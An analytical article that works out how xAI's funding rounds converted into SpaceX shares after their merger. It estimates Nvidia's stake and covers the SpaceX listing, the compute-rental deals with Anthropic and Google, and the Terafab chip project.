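xAI shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. After the five-for-one split, which SpaceX says took effect on 4 May, that became 0.7165 shares.

Tesla's $2,000 million purchase, which became 18,990,195 of these shares, gives the Series E price after the split:

2,000,000,000 / 18,990,195 = $105.32 per share

Dividing the Series E price of $75.46 by 0.7165 gives the same result. The earlier rounds convert in the same way:

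| Round | Price per xAI share | Equivalent per SpaceX share | Value of $1 invested, at the $135 listing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B | $11.97 | $16.71 | $8.08 |
| Series C | $21.65 | $30.22 | $4.47 |
| Series D | $36.56 | $51.03 | $2.65 |
| Series E | $75.46 | $105.32 | $1.28 |

### A merger without a premium

SpaceX does not seem to have paid xAI's shareholders more than the latest share price, although a company that buys another usually does. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, which equals its $230 billion value before the Series E plus the $20 billion it raised. These figures are rounded, so they would not show a premium of 1% or 2%. The cash price is better evidence, because SpaceX paid $75.46 for each xAI share that it bought for cash, exactly the Series E price.

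The value of the other investors' payout depended on the value of SpaceX. The exchange ratio of 0.1433 SpaceX shares per xAI share matches the cash price of $75.46 only if a SpaceX share was worth $526.59 before the split. SpaceX had no public share price in February, and Musk controlled both companies, so independent parties did not negotiate the ratio. If SpaceX shares had been worth 20% less, Series E investors would have received about $60 for each share that had just cost them $75.46. If xAI was overvalued, SpaceX's existing shareholders lost out, because they gave up about a fifth of their company for it.

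The accounts do not show which side did better. SpaceX treats the merger as a transaction between entities under common control, which means the buyer takes over the assets at their existing book values and combines the two companies' past results as if they had always belonged together. The $250 billion valuation therefore did not have to appear on SpaceX's balance sheet.

Series E investors also gave up the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders. In return, they got a share in businesses that did not depend on AI. At the merger's valuations, $1 billion of xAI stock became a stake of about $200 million in xAI and X and $800 million in the rocket and satellite businesses. Any later gain on the shares is therefore a poor measure of how well xAI has done.

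### The listing in June

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June. It offered 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each, or $75 billion, and gave the banks that managed the sale an option on up to 83 million more. With that option, the listing raised nearly $85.7 billion, the most of any listing in history, according to Barchart's *Nvidia Holds More Than 122 Million Shares of SPCX Stock After Q2*.

The listing price was 28% above what Series E investors had paid five or six months earlier. It was also the first price for their shares that many outside buyers had accepted.

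The listing mattered to xAI mainly for the cash. It raised more than four times as much for SpaceX, xAI's owner, as the whole Series E had raised, and most of the buyers did not sell chips or switches. A supplier's investment was valuable to xAI in 2025, when it needed new money every few months and borrowed at 12.5%, but is much less valuable now.

The backers have even less formal influence than before. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, mainly through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Investors who came from xAI hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Nvidia, which has the largest known stake among the Series E investors, owns about 1% of SpaceX.

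### What Nvidia paid

Nvidia held 122.8 million SpaceX shares on 30 June, worth nearly $21 billion. Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026) noted that Nvidia had never before disclosed a value for this position. The article also cited the 2025 report that Nvidia had put up to $2 billion into xAI through the chip-buying vehicle.

These two numbers are for different investments, so the difference between them is not a tenfold gain in less than a year. Even if Nvidia had spent the $2 billion on Series E stock instead, it would have ended up with 19 million SpaceX shares, as Tesla did.

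Nvidia's 122.8 million shares would have cost $12.9 billion if it had bought them all in the Series E, at $105.32 each. It must have paid less if it kept its cheaper shares from the Series C of December 2024.

#### What the filings allow

Nvidia does not disclose in its filings what it paid for xAI shares or when it bought them. A 13F lists only the number of shares and their market value, and the company's accounts combine its private shareholdings, but the totals still narrow the possibilities considerably.

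Nvidia's SpaceX holding corresponds to about 171 million xAI shares. edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026), a copy of a note in Nvidia's annual report, gives these totals for all of its private shareholdings:

| Financial year | Net additions | Unrealised gains |
|---|---|---|
| To 26 January 2025, including the Series C | $1,309 million | $816 million |
| To 25 January 2026, including most of the Series E | $17,444 million | $2,369 million |

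The first row sets an upper limit on Nvidia's Series C purchase. Even if Nvidia had bought nothing else that year, $1,309 million would have paid for only about 60 million Series C shares at $21.65. Nvidia must have acquired at least 111 million of the 171 million shares later.

Few of Nvidia's 111 million shares can have come from the Series D, because SpaceX took nearly a third of that round, leaving about 120 million shares for all other buyers. If Nvidia bought all of its shares in the Series E, it paid $8.4 billion.

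The unrealised gains suggest an even larger purchase. Nvidia raises the book value of its stake in a private company when that company sells comparable shares at a higher price. The share price rose by $53.81 between the Series C and the Series E, so fully revaluing 44 million Series C shares would have accounted for the entire $2,369 million gain for the year. If Nvidia had no more than 44 million of those shares, it needed about 127 million Series E shares to make up the rest of its stake, at a cost of $9.6 billion.

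Some trade press coverage has put Nvidia's Series E purchase at $10 billion. That figure fits all the totals:

- $10 billion bought 132.5 million Series E shares.
- The other 39 million or so, at the Series C price, cost about $840 million, which is within the $1,309 million limit.
- Revaluing those Series C shares to the Series E price would have produced a gain of $2.1 billion, within the $2,369 million limit.
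- Nvidia added about $16.5 billion to its private holdings between late July 2025 and 25 January 2026, so there is room for a $10 billion purchase.

Nvidia therefore most likely paid about $10 billion in the Series E and a little under $1 billion in the Series C. If so, its holding had almost doubled in value by 30 June.

#### Other ways to get the shares

The calculation assumes that all 122.8 million shares came from xAI stock. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to 26 July gives some support for this. Nvidia moved $12.3 billion out of its private holdings in that quarter, mainly because companies it had invested in had begun public trading. At $105.32 a share, that would be 117 million SpaceX shares, or 95% of the holding. The report does not name the companies, so some of the $12.3 billion may be stakes in companies other than SpaceX.

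Nvidia could have bought the remaining shares in the listing or directly from SpaceX. It may also have carried the whole stake at about $100 a share, slightly below the Series E price, because it could not sell the shares freely.

Another possibility is that xAI paid for some chips with shares instead of cash, as at least one other GPU buyer seems to have done. The additions in Nvidia's accounts might then include shares that it didn't pay cash for. There is no direct evidence of such a deal with xAI, and Nvidia would still have given up chips worth billions of dollars.

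Any money Nvidia put into the chip-leasing vehicle is additional. In July, Nvidia estimated its maximum loss at $4.7 billion, including future commitments, on certain stakes in infrastructure financiers, possibly including this vehicle.

#### Half of the Series E

If the $10 billion figure is right, Nvidia supplied half of the $20 billion that xAI announced, rather than the tenth implied by the often-repeated $2 billion figure. Its investment would have covered more than nine months of the AI segment's capital spending at the 2025 rate. That would make the charge of circular financing much stronger for the Series E, although xAI was still free to spend the money elsewhere.

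The size of the purchase also makes the Series E price weaker evidence of what outsiders thought xAI was worth. Fidelity and Baron paid the same price, but the largest buyer would have been a company whose chip profits could offset any loss on the shares. Another $3 billion came from Humain, which had a data centre agreement with xAI. Investors who wanted only a return may have supplied about a third of the round.

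Nvidia could easily afford it. In the quarter to January 2026 it took in $10 billion of revenue about every two weeks.

### The stakes since June

After the listing, SpaceX's share price was about $171 on 30 June, fell to about $125 on 4 August, below the listing price, and recovered to about $151 by 30 September. The September figure is based on the value of Nvidia's holding that Beren (2026), in *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia’s Largest Holding*, took from the latest 13F.

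At that price, everyone who bought in the Series E had a gain of 43%. The table applies it to the holdings whose size is known or can be worked out:

| Investor | SpaceX shares | Date of the share count | Series E cost | Value at the 30 September price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 130.5 million | 30 September | about $10 billion (estimate) | $19.7 billion |
| Humain | about 28.5 million | February, from its announced investment | $3.0 billion | $4.3 billion |
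| Tesla | 19.0 million | March | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Valor, two entities | 8.9 million | May | $940 million (inferred) | $1.3 billion |
| Cisco | 0.24 million | 30 June | $25 million (inferred) | $36 million |

Nvidia's $19.7 billion includes shares it did not buy in the Series E. The other values apply only if the investors have kept their shares since the date given. QIA and MGX have not published how much they invested, but each $1 billion they put into the Series E would have been worth $1.43 billion at the end of September. Their Series C shares, bought a year earlier, would have been worth five times their cost.

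#### Nvidia's extra shares

Nvidia's SpaceX holding grew by 7.7 million shares between the end of June and the end of September, while Nvidia cut its Intel stake by 53.7 million shares, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026). This made SpaceX Nvidia's largest listed investment, at 40.7% of the portfolio, just ahead of Intel at 40.1%.

As Beren noted, the filing does not show where the extra shares came from. Buying them on the stock market would have cost about $1.2 billion at the 30 September price. Nvidia may equally have received them from a fund it had invested in, or under an agreement with SpaceX. Until Nvidia explains the increase, it would be premature to treat it as a sign of new confidence in SpaceX.

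#### Who could sell

When a company lists, its existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price in the first weeks. About $116 billion of SpaceX shares were due to become sellable on 6 August, according to Wallstreetcn coverage listed beside 鲍 (2026), *英伟达首度披露SpaceX持仓，借道xAI间接持有约210亿美元*. One headline called it the largest such release in US stock market history.

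Nvidia's SpaceX shares may still have been restricted in October. According to Beren, short-term restrictions covered $36.9 billion of Nvidia's listed holdings in late July and $21.0 billion in October. Its Intel and SpaceX stakes were each worth nearly $20 billion at the end of September, so the remaining restrictions could not have covered all of both. Nvidia had just sold a quarter of its Intel shares, so the restrictions more likely applied to SpaceX.

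If so, Nvidia kept its SpaceX stake partly because it had to. Its 13F for 31 December will be more informative if the restrictions have ended by then, though a sale would not necessarily mean it had lost faith in its customer. Nvidia sold Intel shares after a large gain, and its product partnership with Intel does not depend on the size of its stake.

Less is known about the other investors. Cisco's June filing shows about as many SpaceX shares as $25 million of Series E stock would have become, so Cisco had probably sold none by then. The last count of Valor's shares is from May, before the listing. The Gulf funds could have sold part of their holdings without the sales showing in their published figures.

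### What xAI bought after the round

Nvidia could also gain from chip sales, and xAI kept buying chips. Valor's vehicle financed about $5.4 billion of them in February and probably a similar amount in April, which would bring the total to nearly $11 billion in the four months after the round. If all the chips were Nvidia's, the company would have made a gross profit of about $8 billion on them.

That is more than the $5.6 billion Nvidia had gained on its 122.8 million xAI-derived shares since the merger, as the share price rose from $105.32 to about $151. But the comparison makes the investment look better than it was, because the investment did not necessarily lead to the sales. By then SpaceX could guarantee xAI's debts.

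SpaceX has since arranged to buy Nvidia's next generation of equipment. Vera Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell chips, began production shipments in the quarter to October, and Beren reported that SpaceX should receive its first deliveries in the first half of 2027. SpaceX also plans to use Nvidia's Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that run ordinary programs alongside the GPUs. It wants them for AI agents, which need more of this processing because they use other software to carry out long tasks. Nvidia would then be selling xAI's owner a product that Intel and AMD have traditionally supplied.

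TechSpot reported that xAI had committed to using only Nvidia hardware in its AI data centres. Such a commitment would be worth far more to Nvidia than the gain on its shares, and it would prevent AMD, a shareholder since the Series C, from supplying those data centres. But TechSpot gave the claim only one sentence, in an article about Nvidia's shareholdings, and did not say whether xAI had signed a contract or merely described its plans.

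It could also hurt Cisco. If "hardware" includes the network, Nvidia's own switches would connect the GPUs, and Cisco would be limited to selling equipment for offices or for links between sites.

Nvidia is also preparing to finance other customers on a much larger scale. In August it signed preliminary agreements with several large investors, who are to provide more than $500 billion over time for AI infrastructure. Nvidia says these investors will assess the risks and supply the money themselves, but that it may support the residual value of some projects. Nvidia would then bear part of the loss if used equipment sold for less than expected, as the investors in Valor's vehicle do.

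### Renting out the chips

xAI bought its GPUs mainly to train and run Grok. In 2026 it also became a landlord. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, and Google $920 million a month:

| Tenant | Per month | Per quarter | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | $3.75 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Google | $0.92 billion | $2.76 billion | $11.0 billion |
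| Both | $2.17 billion | $6.51 billion | $26.0 billion |

The AI segment's revenue in 2025 was $3.2 billion, less than Anthropic alone would pay in three months. A year of rent from both tenants would exceed the $18.8 billion that the segment spent on buildings and equipment from 2023 to 2025.

SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, compared with the $13.0 billion analysts had expected, according to Beren. The AI business, which SpaceX now calls its Super Intelligence segment, brought in $7.6 billion of this, 830% more than a year earlier. If Anthropic paid its full monthly rate throughout the quarter, it accounted for about half of the segment's revenue. If Google did too, the two tenants together accounted for 86%.

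#### Where the money comes from

Critics of circular financing had asked whether users would ever pay enough to cover the cost of xAI's chips. For now, that depends heavily on users of other companies' products. Some of what Anthropic's customers pay for access to its Claude models, for example, reaches SpaceX as rent. This is better evidence of final demand than xAI had in January, when investors and lenders were paying for nearly everything.

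However, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and the full amount would cover eight months of the rent. Nvidia's cash could pass through Anthropic to SpaceX as rent and return to Nvidia as payment for the next set of chips. This loop is longer and harder to trace than a direct investment in xAI, and it matters less if Anthropic can pay the rent from its own sales.

QIA and MGX own shares in both SpaceX, which rents out the chips, and Anthropic, which rents them. A higher rent would help their SpaceX shares and hurt their Anthropic shares. They would gain overall if Anthropic can earn more with the chips than xAI could, which seems likely, since xAI chose to rent them out. The arrangement suits investors who wanted a share in AI without having to pick the winner better than it suits those who bought Series E stock because they expected Grok to beat Claude.

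#### Ninety days' notice

The Anthropic contract is for $15 billion a year in rent, but it can reportedly be ended on 90 days' notice. If so, SpaceX can count on only about three months of rent at any time, or $3.75 billion.

xAI's own lease obligations last much longer than its tenant's. At the end of April, xAI still owed Valor's vehicle $17.4 billion on its five-year leases, which it had to pay whether or not it had a tenant. This is a common risk for companies that take long leases and sublet for shorter terms.

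The risk is small while GPUs are scarce, because if Anthropic left, SpaceX could look for another tenant or use the chips for Grok. But Anthropic would be most likely to leave once computing power had become cheap, and a new tenant would then pay less. Even then, SpaceX's other businesses and the money from the listing make a default on the leases unlikely. Valor's investors and Apollo's lenders are much safer than they were in late 2025, when they depended on xAI alone.

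Nvidia is more exposed than Valor if Anthropic decides to stop renting SpaceX's data centre. SpaceX would still have to honour its existing leases, but it could order fewer new chips. Its share price would probably fall too, because the rent supplies so much of the AI segment's revenue. Nvidia would then lose chip sales as well as value on its SpaceX shares.

### Terafab

SpaceX is also working with Tesla and Intel on Terafab, a joint project to manufacture chips for Musk's companies. If it succeeds, xAI could replace some of its Nvidia GPUs with chips made in-house and keep the large profit margin it now pays to Nvidia.

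Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it keeps roughly $4 billion from a $5.4 billion purchase like those of Valor's vehicle, before research and other operating costs. A company that buys tens of billions of dollars of chips could therefore spend a great deal on its own factory and still save money.

The partners may not succeed. An advanced chip factory takes years to build and equip, and a new one usually produces many faulty chips before its owners learn to run it well. The partners also need a competitive chip design and software that lets xAI's engineers move their work off Nvidia's CUDA. Intel has manufactured chips and Tesla has designed them for its cars, but neither has displaced Nvidia in training large AI models. The planned Vera Rubin deliveries suggest that SpaceX still expects to need Nvidia in 2027.

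Terafab also seems to conflict with the reported promise to use only Nvidia hardware. At least one of the two plans will have to change unless Terafab's chips go into cars, robots and satellites, or the promise ends before the factory is ready.

Nvidia's shares in SpaceX would help offset its lost chip profits if Terafab worked. The stake was worth $19.7 billion at the end of September, as much as the gross profit on about $26 billion of chips. That $26 billion is twice the AI segment's capital spending in 2025, so Nvidia could lose a couple of years of orders at the 2025 rate before the lost profit exceeded the value of the stake. A successful Terafab might also raise the value of Nvidia's shares in SpaceX and Intel.

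The stake is not enough to stop the project, though, because Musk controls SpaceX's votes. SpaceX remains a customer because it cannot yet get enough computing power of the same quality elsewhere.
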